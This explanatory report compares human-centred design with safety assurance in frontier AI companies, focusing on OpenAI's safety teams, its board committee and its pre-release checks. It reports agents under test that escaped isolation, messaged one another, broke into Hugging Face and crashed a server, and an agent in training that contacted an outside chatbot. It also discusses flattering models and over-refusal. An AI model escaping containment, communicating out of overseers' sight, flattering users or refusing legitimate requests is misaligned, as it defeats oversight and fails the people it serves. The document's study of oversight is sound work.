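# Human-centred design and safety assurance in frontier AI companies: where they conflict and how their results are judged

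## What do human-centred design and safety assurance each ask of an AI system?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build them and offer them to the public mainly as chatbots. Some staff at these companies work to make the product useful and considerate to the people who use it. Much of this work has an older name, human-centred design, which means developing a product by studying the people who use it or are affected by it, and by testing and revising designs with them. Other staff work on safety assurance, which means producing evidence and arguments that justify confidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

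Both disciplines began outside AI. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (Xu, 2026) traces human-centred design to the personal-computer boom of the 1980s, when ordinary people began buying computers that engineers had designed for experts. Safety assurance developed in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, where one failure can kill many people.

### The human-centred design cycle

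The international standard for human-centred design is ISO 9241-210, part of ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2019). ISO is the International Organization for Standardization, a federation of national standards bodies. It wrote the text with vending machines, websites and process control systems in view, and ISO confirmed it as current in 2025. The work has four activities:

1. **Understand the context of use.** The team finds out who the users are, what they want to get done, with what resources, and in what physical, social and organisational surroundings.
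2. **Specify the user requirements.** The team turns needs into requirements and settles the trade-offs where requirements pull against each other.
3. **Produce design solutions.** Rough sketches come first, then prototypes that people can try.
4. **Evaluate the designs.** Users try the prototypes and the team compares the results with the requirements. Surveys, field reports and long-term monitoring carry on after release.

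The team then repeats the process. ISO's practical reason for this is that, at the start, nobody can specify every detail of how people and a computer will interact, and many needs become clear only when users react to a proposed design.

The team is trying to raise usability, which ISO defines as the extent to which specified users can achieve specified goals with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction in a specified context of use. Effectiveness covers accuracy and completeness. Efficiency is the time, effort and money spent for the result. Satisfaction is how far the user's physical, mental and emotional responses meet that user's needs and expectations. The word "specified" matters because a product's usability depends on who is using it, what they are doing and where.

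Human-centred design is awkward to apply to a chatbot because the same model serves many different groups of users. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, a Stanford University survey by Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), lists among them students with homework, professionals writing reports, non-native speakers who need a translation, and people looking for mental health support. A design team can study any one of these groups closely, but it can hardly study them all.

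Human-centred design also considers people who never use the product. ISO chose "human-centred" over "user-centred" for this reason, though it concedes that practitioners often use the terms interchangeably. Ziems and colleagues point out that when a physician uses a language model to take clinical notes, the patient has a stake in the result, and relatives, insurers and hospital administrators may too. They suggest asking who has little voice in the design and who is most likely to be harmed, but offer no formula for ranking these people.

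### What "human-centred" means when the product is AI

Researchers do not agree on what makes an AI system human-centred. Pyae (2025), in *What is Human-Centeredness in Human-Centered AI?*, reviewed 81 definitions of human-centred AI, drew 78 attributes from them, and cut the list to 26 with the help of a 15-person expert panel. When 120 practitioners then rated each attribute from 1 to 7, "human values" ranked highest, with a mean of 5.91. "Human control" averaged 5.38, and opinions of it varied more (a standard deviation of 1.45, against 1.08 for values). Pyae recruited the respondents through email, social media and messaging apps, and their knowledge of AI ranged from basic to expert, so the ranking is weak evidence about frontier companies in particular. The disagreement over control still matters because the best-known framework in the field centres on it.

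*What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* (Guest, 2025) compares academic, IBM and European Union usage and finds four themes mixed together: supporting human skills, building in values such as transparency, taking human performance as the benchmark, and studying machines with the methods of psychology. A team could pursue the last two without making anything better for a user. Guest argues that all AI involves humans because it takes over some of their mental work, so the useful question is what a given use does to the person's own abilities. For example, a calculator helps an adult who can already add but harms a child who has yet to learn.

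The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman developed the framework that puts human control at the centre. Engineers had long ranked automation on a ten-step ladder, which Sheridan and Verplank published in 1978. At the bottom a person takes every decision, and at the top the computer acts and ignores the person. On this ladder, more automation always means less human control. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) replaced the ladder with two axes, one for automation and one for control, and argued that good design can achieve high levels of both. For example, a phone camera sets focus and aperture and corrects for a shaking hand, but the user frames the picture and can tap the screen to move the focus.

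Shneiderman allows exceptions, such as airbags and pacemakers, which must act faster than anyone could decide, and piano playing, where the player wants no automation at all. Too much automation, though, leaves people unable to step in, and too much human control lets them make deadly mistakes.

Shneiderman's medical example is a pump that lets hospital patients give themselves pain medication. In a simple version, the patient squeezes a trigger for a dose, and an interlock (a device that blocks an action under set conditions) enforces a wait of six to ten minutes between doses and caps the total over one to four hours. In the version Shneiderman prefers, sensors and machine learning also adjust the dose, the patient can find out why limits exist, and a hospital control centre monitors hundreds of pumps. The patient has real control, but within limits set by someone else.

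These examples show that high automation and high control can coexist in a device with a narrow job, but not that they can coexist in a chatbot. Shneiderman places complex, poorly understood tasks at the research frontier, and lists objective measures of control and autonomy among the things researchers still need to develop.

### Safety assurance in nuclear power and aviation

A safety team starts from what could go wrong, rather than from the user as a design team does. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) describes the method in *Safety cases*, its guidance to inspectors. The operator of a plant first looks systematically for every significant fault and hazard, inside and outside the plant, and estimates how likely each is and what would follow. The operator then states claims about how the plant will stay safe in normal running and in accidents, and supports each claim with argument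 and verifiable evidence. Together these form a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. ONR also expects the operator to point out where the case is optimistic, uncertain or weak.

The last step is to limit the conditions of use. According to ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*, the standard site licence obliges the operator to identify the conditions and limits that safety requires. ONR's *Limits and conditions for nuclear safety (Operating Rules)* gives the example of allowing only one container of a certain type at a time in a certain glovebox (a sealed cabinet for handling dangerous material), a rule an operator can check at a glance. Limits also need a margin for instrument error, so that a breach cannot go unnoticed because the reading is within the limit. ONR tells inspectors to challenge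 any operating rule that serves a commercial target.

The standard is acceptable risk rather than zero risk. British law requires operators to reduce risk to "as low as reasonably practicable", even when it is already within the limits. The Office for Nuclear Regulation wants the safety case for controlling a hazard to be in place before the risk exists, and an adequate case for each stage of a project before that stage begins.

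Aviation works similarly, with regulators such as the US Federal Aviation Administration certifying designs. Shneiderman describes one interlock that lets pilots engage reverse thrust only when a gauge in the landing gear shows that the aircraft is on the ground. He also describes the failure of an automatic control system on the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed. The system relied on a single sensor. Its designers believed the system could not fail, so the manual did not mention it and pilots were not trained to override it. A proper search for hazards would have caught the reliance on one sensor, and a proper study of the users would have caught the missing instructions.

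It is uncertain how much of this applies to a chatbot. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a February 2025 research workshop at the University of Pennsylvania, records that participants had no single concise definition of safety. An engineer can write down a condition for a small drone, such as "does not hit the ceiling", and sometimes prove that the controller meets it, but there is no such formula for "gives no harmful medical advice". Formal proof works poorly for large models and for properties that depend on meaning, while testing gives no guarantee about untested cases. The participants added that designers must assume that users will make errors, game the system or use it for unintended purposes.

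### How post-training shapes a chatbot

Both disciplines act on a chatbot largely through post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how it behaves towards users. *Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Zhao, Ziems and colleagues, 2026), a June 2026 report from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, explains that a model first learns from an enormous collection of web pages, books and computer code. This gives it language and a great deal of information, but does not make it a dependable assistant.

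Developers then train the chatbot on requests paired with suitable answers written by people or other models, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Next, raters rank several answers to the same request. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers use the rankings to train a second model that scores answers, then use the scores as a reward signal to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A newer method, direct preference optimization, trains the chatbot on the ranked pairs without a separate scoring model. Developers may also train the chatbot to follow a written set of principles. Once the product is live, separate "guardrail" models can screen what users type and what the chatbot answers.

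Zhao and colleagues call the phrase "human preferences" misleading because people hold different values and expectations. Ziems and colleagues note that a project manager or client often decides which values raters apply in their rankings. Fine-tuning can also teach a model the style of a good answer without the reasoning behind it, and users may then trust the model too much.

Both disciplines also shape the same model during post-training, which developers use to make it more helpful and less harmful. An adjustment for one purpose can change behaviour that matters for the other.

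### One medical question, two kinds of scrutiny

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot late at night how much paracetamol to give a feverish two-year-old. The table shows what each discipline would look at first.

| | Human-centred design | Safety assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Whom to plan for | The typical user: a tired parent who needs a clear answer | The worst case: a parent who gives the weight in the wrong units, or someone planning an overdose who poses as a parent |
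| Whose interests come first | The user: the parent at the keyboard | Third parties: the child, who never sees the chat |
| What counts as success | Satisfaction: the parent understands the answer and can act on it | Bounded risk: dangerous doses appear less often than a stated limit, across many wordings of the question |
| What follows a test | Continual revision: the team improves the answer and tries it on parents again | A fixed tested version: the evidence covers the model that the team tested, and an update needs a fresh look |

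These are differences of emphasis. ISO's definition of usability includes accuracy, so a pleasant answer that gives the wrong dose also fails on design grounds. Under ISO's approach, the team must also consider the child's needs. In safety assurance, ONR wants the people who will use a safety case to help prepare it, and describes its development as iterative.

Some measures satisfy both the design and safety teams. If the chatbot asks for the child's weight and repeats the units back, the parent gets a better answer and a dangerous error becomes less likely. It is harder to satisfy both teams when the user is planning an overdose. A chatbot that refuses all questions about doses gives that person less help, but it also turns away every worried parent. Refusing or blocking a legitimate request, such as the parent's, because it resembles a harmful one is called over-refusal.

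The bottom row of the table is probably the hardest to reconcile. Nuclear operators also revise their plants, but they put each change through formal control and update the safety case to match. A company that keeps post-training its chatbot in response to feedback has to repeat its safety tests each time or explain why the old results still hold. Either is a real burden for a design team that wants to try a new version every week.

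### Is safety in tension with human-centred design, or part of it?

The Stanford report names three properties that responsible deployment needs. It defines interpretability as the ability to understand how a model turns inputs into outputs, and steerability as the ability to adapt the model's behaviour to a user's preferences, language or role. It defines safety as the ability to prevent undesirable outputs. Zhao and colleagues say the three "often exist in tension with each other".

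In the longer survey behind the report, Ziems and colleagues argue that a model that adapts readily to each user's wishes may adapt past a safety constraint, while rigid guardrails keep it from meeting legitimate needs. Interpretability can also suffer. Quite different reward functions can produce similar behaviour, so researchers cannot tell from the behaviour which one training instilled. The survey also describes the properties as complementary, because a developer who can find the internal features behind harmful answers may be able to remove them. The argument is conceptual, so it shows where conflicts can arise but not how often they do or how serious they are.

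Other writers treat safety as a goal of human-centred design. Shneiderman's stated goal is systems that are "reliable, safe and trustworthy". In his account, reliability comes from sound engineering, safety from a management culture that reports and reviews failures, and trustworthiness from independent oversight. Xu defines human-centred AI partly by its aim of serving people without harming them. ISO lists reduced risk of harm among the benefits of a usable system. Zhao and colleagues also lean towards this view when they discuss safety on its own. A model that refuses harmless questions or flatters its users may be "safe by conventional definitions" and still fail those users, and they want the definition of safety to include human flourishing.

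On that wider definition, a chatbot that turns the parent away creates a safety risk as well as being unhelpful, because the child still has a fever and the parent may now guess the dose. This seems right as far as it goes, and it is a fair criticism of any safety test that counts every refusal as a success. But it does not settle what to do about the person planning an overdose. There is still a choice between helping the parent and protecting that person, even though both now count as safety.

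Widening the definition also raises the question of who decides it. Ziems and colleagues cite evidence that judgements of what is safe vary with ethnicity, age and gender, and that people within the same community disagree. A broad goal is also harder to assure than a narrow one. A team can set a limit on how often dangerous doses appear and test against it, but a limit for flourishing is much harder to write. ISO says its standard does not cover health or safety in detail, so a design team that accepts safety as part of its job has to find methods for demonstrating it elsewhere.

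## Who does safety, ethics and design work inside the AI companies?

AI companies organise safety, ethics and design work in three main ways. A central team reviews what other teams build, specialists work inside the research and product teams, or a committee outside the normal management chain oversees everyone else and can hold back a release. Large developers usually combine these. OpenAI is a useful example because it has reorganised its safety staff several times, and because a court case and agreements with two state attorneys general have made some of its internal arrangements public.

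### OpenAI's safety teams

OpenAI's safety teams have been part of its research organisation since July 2026. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, announced the change in a memo seen by WIRED. The teams report to Mia Glaese, who already headed alignment (getting a model to do what its developers and users intend) and became vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams before, became interim head of safety systems under Glaese.

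Jain took over from Johannes Heidecke, who left after two years in the post. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, Heidecke's job covered alignment, tests for dangerous capabilities and rule-based reward systems, which score a model's answers against written rules during post-training. One department therefore helped shape how ChatGPT treats ordinary users and tested whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

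The team that ran those tests is called Preparedness, and its status is disputed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and given its work to senior staff in existing teams, with separate owners for biological risk and for cyberattacks. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. In both accounts, responsibility is divided by subject and Jain oversees all of it, but they differ on whether a team still exists below that level. Constantin argues that no single team now has a full view of the risks. If so, a danger that combines two subjects, such as a model that uses hacking skills to escape human control, could be left without anyone responsible for it.

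OpenAI also brought design work closer to model training in September 2025, when it moved its Model Behavior team, about 14 researchers who shaped ChatGPT's personality, into the larger post-training group. The team's research included sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or users' interests. OpenAI also had a head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, until August 2026, according to a Financial Times report cited in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit*.

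Designers and ethicists have no named part in OpenAI's rules for severe risks. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European law, is a frontier safety framework, meaning a company's published rules linking dangerous capabilities to the safeguards required before further training or release. The people who may propose changes are the heads of safety systems and of preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer, the general counsel, the executive leadership, and the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that makes recommendations on whether a model's risks are acceptable. The legal department decides which updates are required and oversees them. A product chief could take part as an executive, but nobody on the list has the job of studying users. Users have a role later, when their support tickets and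 complaints may alert the company to an incident.

The framework's scope partly explains this. Its examples of severe harm are a single incident with more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage. A chatbot that gives a parent the wrong paracetamol dose falls far below that threshold, even if it repeats the mistake with many parents on different days. Harmful manipulation is the category closest to a designer's concerns, and OpenAI calls its approach to it "exploratory". The company defines the category mainly by influence operations and election interference, and expects to address it more by monitoring after release than by testing beforehand. A company organised this way can have a large safety department and still leave everyday harms to the people responsible for the product.

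### The committee above OpenAI's management

A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the for-profit company, OpenAI Group. The Foundation appoints all the company's directors and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee governs safety and security practices in both organisations. OpenAI has said that the committee, along with the full board, can delay a release until safety concerns are addressed.

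The committee has become more independent since it began. When OpenAI set it up in May 2024, its members included the chief executive, Sam Altman, who was therefore helping to oversee his own decisions (OpenAI, 2024). Altman left in September 2024, and the computer scientist Zico Kolter became chair. Under the agreements that let OpenAI restructure in October 2025, Kolter sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's. Fortune (2025) reported that Kolter can still attend all of the company's board meetings and see the information the board receives about AI safety decisions.

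Most of the other Foundation directors are also directors of the company, so they are supervising themselves. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, objects to this overlap and adds that two directors whom OpenAI appointed to both boards, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run businesses that are prominent OpenAI customers. The agreements try to address this conflict by requiring the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding on safety and security. But OpenAI has not published how it interprets "safety and security", so outsiders cannot tell which decisions the rule covers.

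The Foundation has its own financial interest in the company. When the restructuring closed, it held a 26% stake, then worth about $130 billion, which is meant to fund charity. If delaying a release lowers the company's value, the Foundation has less to give away. Separating the boards would therefore not remove every commercial reason to approve a release.

The agreements also required that, within a year, a second director serve only on the Foundation's board. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain complained that OpenAI had not named one. The OpenAI Foundation has since appointed Paul Christiano, who has joined the safety committee and will attend the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback, and later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. With this background,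 he can question the committee's technical briefings in detail.

Christiano's appointment to OpenAI's committee also deprives the US government's model testers of some of his expertise, which few people have. He remains a senior adviser at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates frontier models, but will take no part there in OpenAI matters or in any model evaluation.

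Some evidence suggests that the committee uses its power. Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit over OpenAI's change of structure, that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. Kolter said its requests for more information had held up a release on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back. This testimony is stronger evidence than a governance document, but it would be stronger still if anyone had disclosed which models the committee delayed and what OpenAI changed in the meantime.

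It is less clear how much the committee can find out for itself. Its members work part-time and rely on briefings from the company's leaders and contact with its safety teams. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation has staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although the Foundation had hired people to make grants.

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped their closed environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The models were running as agents, AI systems that use tools such as a browser or a command line to carry out a task over many steps. Staff had noticed as early as May that agents meant to be isolated were leaving one another messages, but did not understand what this meant. On June 27, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required".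 When agents crashed an internal server on July 4, the company patched it and resumed the tests three days later.

Employees made each of these decisions within hours or days, before any release was being considered. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warnings. OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee the investigation. But a board committee with a veto over releases can do little about decisions it never hears of, and the harm here came from models OpenAI had not released.

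OpenAI's written rules have also lagged behind its organisation. The *Frontier Governance Framework* refers readers to the older *Preparedness Framework* for details of who decides on deployment. As of September 2026, OpenAI had not revised the *Preparedness Framework* since April 2025, six months before the restructuring, so the document did not mention that the committee now belongs to the Foundation. In August OpenAI had promised to update it.

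### Other developers

By its own account in 2025, Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had research teams for alignment, interpretability and societal impacts, a Frontier Red Team that tests for dangerous capabilities, and a Safeguards team that works against misuse. One executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, is responsible for ensuring that the company follows its frontier safety framework. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, took that post in 2024 while also serving as chief science officer. Like Glaese at OpenAI, Kaplan was responsible for both advancing research and restraining it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects some of the company's directors.

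Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, relied more on internal committees. In April 2025 it described a Responsibility and Safety Council, which reviews research and projects against the company's AI principles. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, who led responsibility work, chaired it together. A separate council led by Shane Legg, a co-founder, advised on risks from AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Members of such councils know the technology and can reach senior management quickly. But executives led both councils, and neither had the independence from management that Kolter has through his seat on a separate board.

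Microsoft had the clearest mix of central review and local specialists. Its Office of Responsible AI, set up in 2019, writes company-wide policy and reviews proposed uses that could seriously affect people's lives or rights. In 2024 Microsoft also said that responsible-AI leads in its divisions helped product teams apply the policy, and that a board committee oversaw the programme. The arrangement suits a company that puts AI into hundreds of products, too many for a central office to follow.

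Outsiders know less about the remaining companies. Elon Musk's xAI proposed in 2025 to give each major risk a named owner, much as OpenAI now divides its work by subject. DeepSeek, one of China's leading developers, had published no frontier safety framework by mid-2025, so outsiders had no such document to consult about who was responsible for what.

### What each arrangement gains and loses

| Arrangement | Expertise | Independence | Influence |
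|---|---|---|---|
| Central review team | Sees many products and can compare them, but knows each one less well | Has its own manager, so it can report bad news without a product chief's consent | May arrive when the design is settled and the launch date is public |
| Specialists inside research and product teams | Know the model and its users in detail, but have fewer colleagues in their own field | Answer to a manager who also has a launch to deliver | Can change a design early, but may be unable to stop it late |
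| Separate committee | Depends on its members, and on what the staff tell it | Strongest when members have no management role or financial stake | Can stop a release, but sees few everyday decisions |

Chen told staff that safety should merge with research so that safety work would have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. The memo also gave as a reason that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them at shorter intervals. A safety team that examines only finished models has less time for each one as the intervals shrink, but it can start sooner if it takes part in training. Critics cited by The Next Web reply that a safety team inside research has less independence and less leverage to delay a product.

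Both points are sound, and they apply at different stages of development. Suppose an early version of a chatbot answers questions about medicine doses too confidently. A specialist on the post-training team can notice this in the first week and change the reward signal with very little work. If the same fault turns up two days before launch, the specialist's manager has already promised a date, and the specialist may need that manager's support for the next promotion, so it helps to have someone who doesn't report to that manager.

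Experience from social media supports bringing specialists in early. *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash* (Vykhrest, 2025) draws on work in trust and safety, the departments that deal with abuse on online platforms, including a period at TikTok. Early moderation teams often built their systems without considering cultural context, and removed both too much and too little. The large platforms later brought regional and subject specialists into mixed teams that shaped the rules. Vykhrest wants AI companies to do the same, using child development experts on products for minors and mental health professionals on companion chatbots, and to include these specialists in decisions as well as consultations. According to Vykhrest, Anthropic and OpenAI already have such experts on their safety teams. This is a practitioner's argument, not a measured comparison, but it fits human-centred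 design, which favours learning about users before the design is fixed because later changes take more work.

The arrangements work best together because each makes up for weaknesses in the others. OpenAI has specialists close to the models and a committee that can stop a release. It seems to lack a strong middle layer of people who can consider several subjects together, do not depend on the research organisation for their careers, and have time to tell the committee what it should be asking about. A few full-time staff working only for the committee would be a cheap way to fill some of that gap.

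### What staff have told interviewers

Organisation charts don't show whether anybody listens to the people on them. Researchers asked staff about this directly in three academic studies, but all three drew on the technology industry in general and came out before any AI company had published a frontier safety framework. They therefore describe the industry's past more than frontier developers today.

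*Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) describes "ethics owners", employees whose job was to turn public criticism of technology companies into internal practice. They had to work within Silicon Valley's beliefs that talented engineers can be trusted to judge for themselves, that technical problems have technical fixes, and that the market sets the limits of what a company can do. Ethics work that fitted these beliefs, such as a checklist or a software tool, was accepted more easily than work that questioned whether to build a product.

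For *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners at 19 organisations. Much of the responsible AI work the practitioners described was a reaction to bad publicity or outside pressure. Companies often left this work out of performance reviews, so people did it on top of their official jobs. The practitioners wanted it to become part of ordinary product development, with clear responsibilities and rewards.

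Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed about 25 people for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* and found three obstacles to ethics work. Launches took priority over ethics. Companies rewarded what they could measure, and ethical improvement is hard to measure. Frequent reorganisations broke up the working relationships that ethics staff relied on to get things done. Raising a concern was therefore a personal risk, especially for people from marginalised backgrounds.

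None of these samples can show how common a problem is, and people with grievances may be more willing to talk. Still, more recent accounts of work at OpenAI resemble their findings. Fortune (2024) reported that Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, often had to settle arguments between safety-minded researchers and the commercial team. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in 2026 after three and a half years. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) summarises his essay in The Atlantic, which blames the company's culture rather than any missing rule. The essay argues that OpenAI rushes from one launch to the next, leaving too little room for care. OpenAI responded that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

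Robinson's account carries some weight because writing launch reports requires collecting evidence from many teams against a deadline. It is also the view of one person who chose to leave. But Ali and colleagues heard the same complaint about launches years earlier from people in other jobs, which makes it harder to attribute to one employee's disappointment.

### Dissolved and merged teams

Technology companies have repeatedly broken up teams of this kind. Google kept its Ethical AI team but lost both its leaders. Timnit Gebru left in December 2020 after a dispute about a paper on the risks of large language models, in what she called a firing and Google called a resignation. Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell two months later and put the team under a new head of responsible AI.

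In March 2023 Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team, whose specialists had worked alongside product teams to help designers and engineers apply the company's AI principles, but kept its central reviewers in the Office of Responsible AI. Meta did roughly the opposite that November, when it split up its Responsible AI team and moved most of the members to its generative AI products, saying that this would bring them closer to the development of core products.

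OpenAI has made such changes most often, with five between May 2024 and July 2026. In 2023 it promised 20% of its computing power to a Superalignment team, which was to work out how to control AI systems more capable than people. It dissolved the team in May 2024, after both leaders had left. One of them, Jan Leike, said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to CBS News' *OpenAI leader Jan Leike resigns*. In October 2024 the company disbanded its team for AGI Readiness (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can) and moved the staff to other teams. It disbanded Mission Alignment in February 2026. The merger with research and the disputed change to Preparedness both came that July.

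A team's name is a poor guide to what is lost when the team closes. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* describes Mission Alignment as seven people who promoted the company's stated mission. *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of the team's job as keeping AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". The second description suggests a far greater loss of technical safety work than the first. OpenAI called the change routine and gave all seven people other roles, with the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, becoming "chief futurist".

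Staff counts would be more informative, but the public ones are rough. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that August that about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety remained. This is one former employee's estimate, and it excludes people doing other safety work, such as fighting fraud or testing ChatGPT's answers about self-harm. It does show a loss of experience in AGI safety, because Kokotajlo was counting departures from the company, not transfers within it.

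A reorganisation by itself proves little about how much safety work a company does, because the same people may continue under another manager, perhaps with more influence. The reorganisation does show who can now overrule them, and it breaks up working relationships. Five changes in two years are therefore better evidence of disruption than of a decision to care less about safety. To tell whether the work shrank, an outsider would need to know how many people did it before and after, how much computing power they had, and how often their objections changed a product.

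OpenAI could publish some of this soon, because the restructuring agreements require it to report publicly each year on progress towards its mission. Not For Private Gain has asked the company to include the safety committee's funding, staff and access to OpenAI's technology, with figures that outsiders can compare from year to year.

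## What must be shown before a model is released, and who can stop it?

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can delay a release, but staff test a model well before the committee considers it. Some of these tests are launch-blocking evaluations, meaning a failure should stop the release. For the other tests, staff record the result and weigh it against everything else. A company's choice of blocking tests shows which results it requires before releasing a model.

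### OpenAI's checks in May 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes these checks in detail. The company published it after withdrawing an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users. Engineers tested many small changes to post-training separately, then combined them into one candidate model. The candidate went through its own checks because changes that look harmless individually can do damage together.

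| Check | What it looked for | Who judged | If the model did badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations (prepared tasks, no live users) | Skill at maths, coding and chat; personality; general usefulness | Staff, from the scores | Staff weighed the result |
| Expert spot checks | Whether the model felt helpful, respectful and true to OpenAI's written principles | Experienced model designers | Staff weighed their opinion |
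| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm that a malicious user could do directly | Staff, against a "safety bar" | The launch stopped |
| Tests of hallucination (making things up) and deception | Misbehaviour by the model itself | Staff | Staff mostly recorded the result to track progress |
| Frontier-risk evaluations, for the most capable models | Ability to help with severe harm, such as a bioweapon | The Safety Advisory Group, which advised management | The launch waited for adequate safeguards |
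| Red teaming, for frontier models and risky new features | Weaknesses that people find by attacking the model | Internal and outside testers | OpenAI gave no rule |
| Small A/B test | Thumbs up or down, preferences between answers, usage | Live users, through aggregate figures | Staff weighed the result |

An A/B test gives different versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of live users. This test came after the safety checks, which makes sense because it exposes real people to the candidate model.

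OpenAI also tested answers about suicide and health, but did not say whether a bad result would stop a launch. This matters to the parent asking about paracetamol, because a chatbot that confidently invents a dose is hallucinating, and in 2025 a poor hallucination score did not usually block a release.

The checks could also disagree, and OpenAI described no rule for settling disagreements. Before the update it later withdrew, offline scores and A/B results looked good, but some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, and OpenAI launched it anyway. In its account, OpenAI attributes the decision only to "we", so readers cannot tell which person or committee had the final say over an ordinary ChatGPT update.

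OpenAI promised to start formally treating problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's impression and the A/B results were good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before launch.

The promise was a real change because it gave the people who study how a model behaves towards users some of the power that those who study misuse already had. But it is hard to carry out. A team can fail a model for giving dangerous instructions in more than a set share of tests, but there is no obvious pass mark for a concern like "this version feels too eager to please". A company could get round this by letting a named reviewer stop a launch on judgement alone and requiring anyone who overrules that reviewer to write down why, though OpenAI's 2025 account did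 not go that far.

### Three reviews instead of one

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, moves the checks much earlier. OpenAI now divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document. Before moving to the next stage, a model must pass a safety review that covers both the model and its safeguards. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may halt training or withhold the model from release.

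During research, staff train and test the model in isolation. OpenAI accepts that it cannot rely on the model to behave well at this stage. Internal deployment begins when employees use the model for ordinary work, for example through a staff version of ChatGPT. The model can then reach the internet, the company's source code and its Slack messages, which OpenAI calls a large change in risk. Before internal deployment, testers check whether the model tries to get round security restrictions and whether people could detect misbehaviour. They also replay records of past coding work to see how the model would have acted.

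External deployment requires a broader set of safety tests. For its most advanced models, OpenAI repeats automated attacks and publishes a system card, a developer's report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. The most capable models also go to outside testers, and staff recheck any warnings that came up while employees used the model. Separately, outside assessors have begun to examine OpenAI's safety work, though NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports complaints that their access is too narrow.

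The review before internal deployment is the most important addition. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July were unreleased, so a review just before launch would have come too late. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) already required safeguards before large-scale internal use of models with strong hacking abilities. The review described in the November account covers the move into internal use more generally.

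OpenAI has also shown that it will stop work during training. On September 20, 2026, according to 日本時事新聞, an agent in training found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 while it looked for the cause. This is the company's own account, but it is unlikely to have invented such a long and costly pause.

Who decides is less clear than the order of the reviews. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group *may* examine the decisions at each stage, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees them. The group has a firmer role after an incident. Any employee can propose that OpenAI disclose the incident, and if colleagues disagree, the group decides.

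The tests that 日本時事新聞 lists for these reviews cover models that break restrictions and users who want to attack someone, but not flattery or poor everyday advice. It is therefore unclear how far OpenAI has kept its 2025 promise to let personality faults block a launch.

### OpenAI's thresholds for severe harm

Companies publish their criteria for the most serious dangers in frontier safety frameworks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, proposed such policies in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve of them.

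OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that a High model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical model could open new ones. For example, a High model gives a novice meaningfully more help in making a known biological or chemical weapon than the tools available in 2021. A Critical model could help an expert create a highly dangerous new biological or chemical threat, or could carry out the whole engineering process itself when connected to laboratory equipment.

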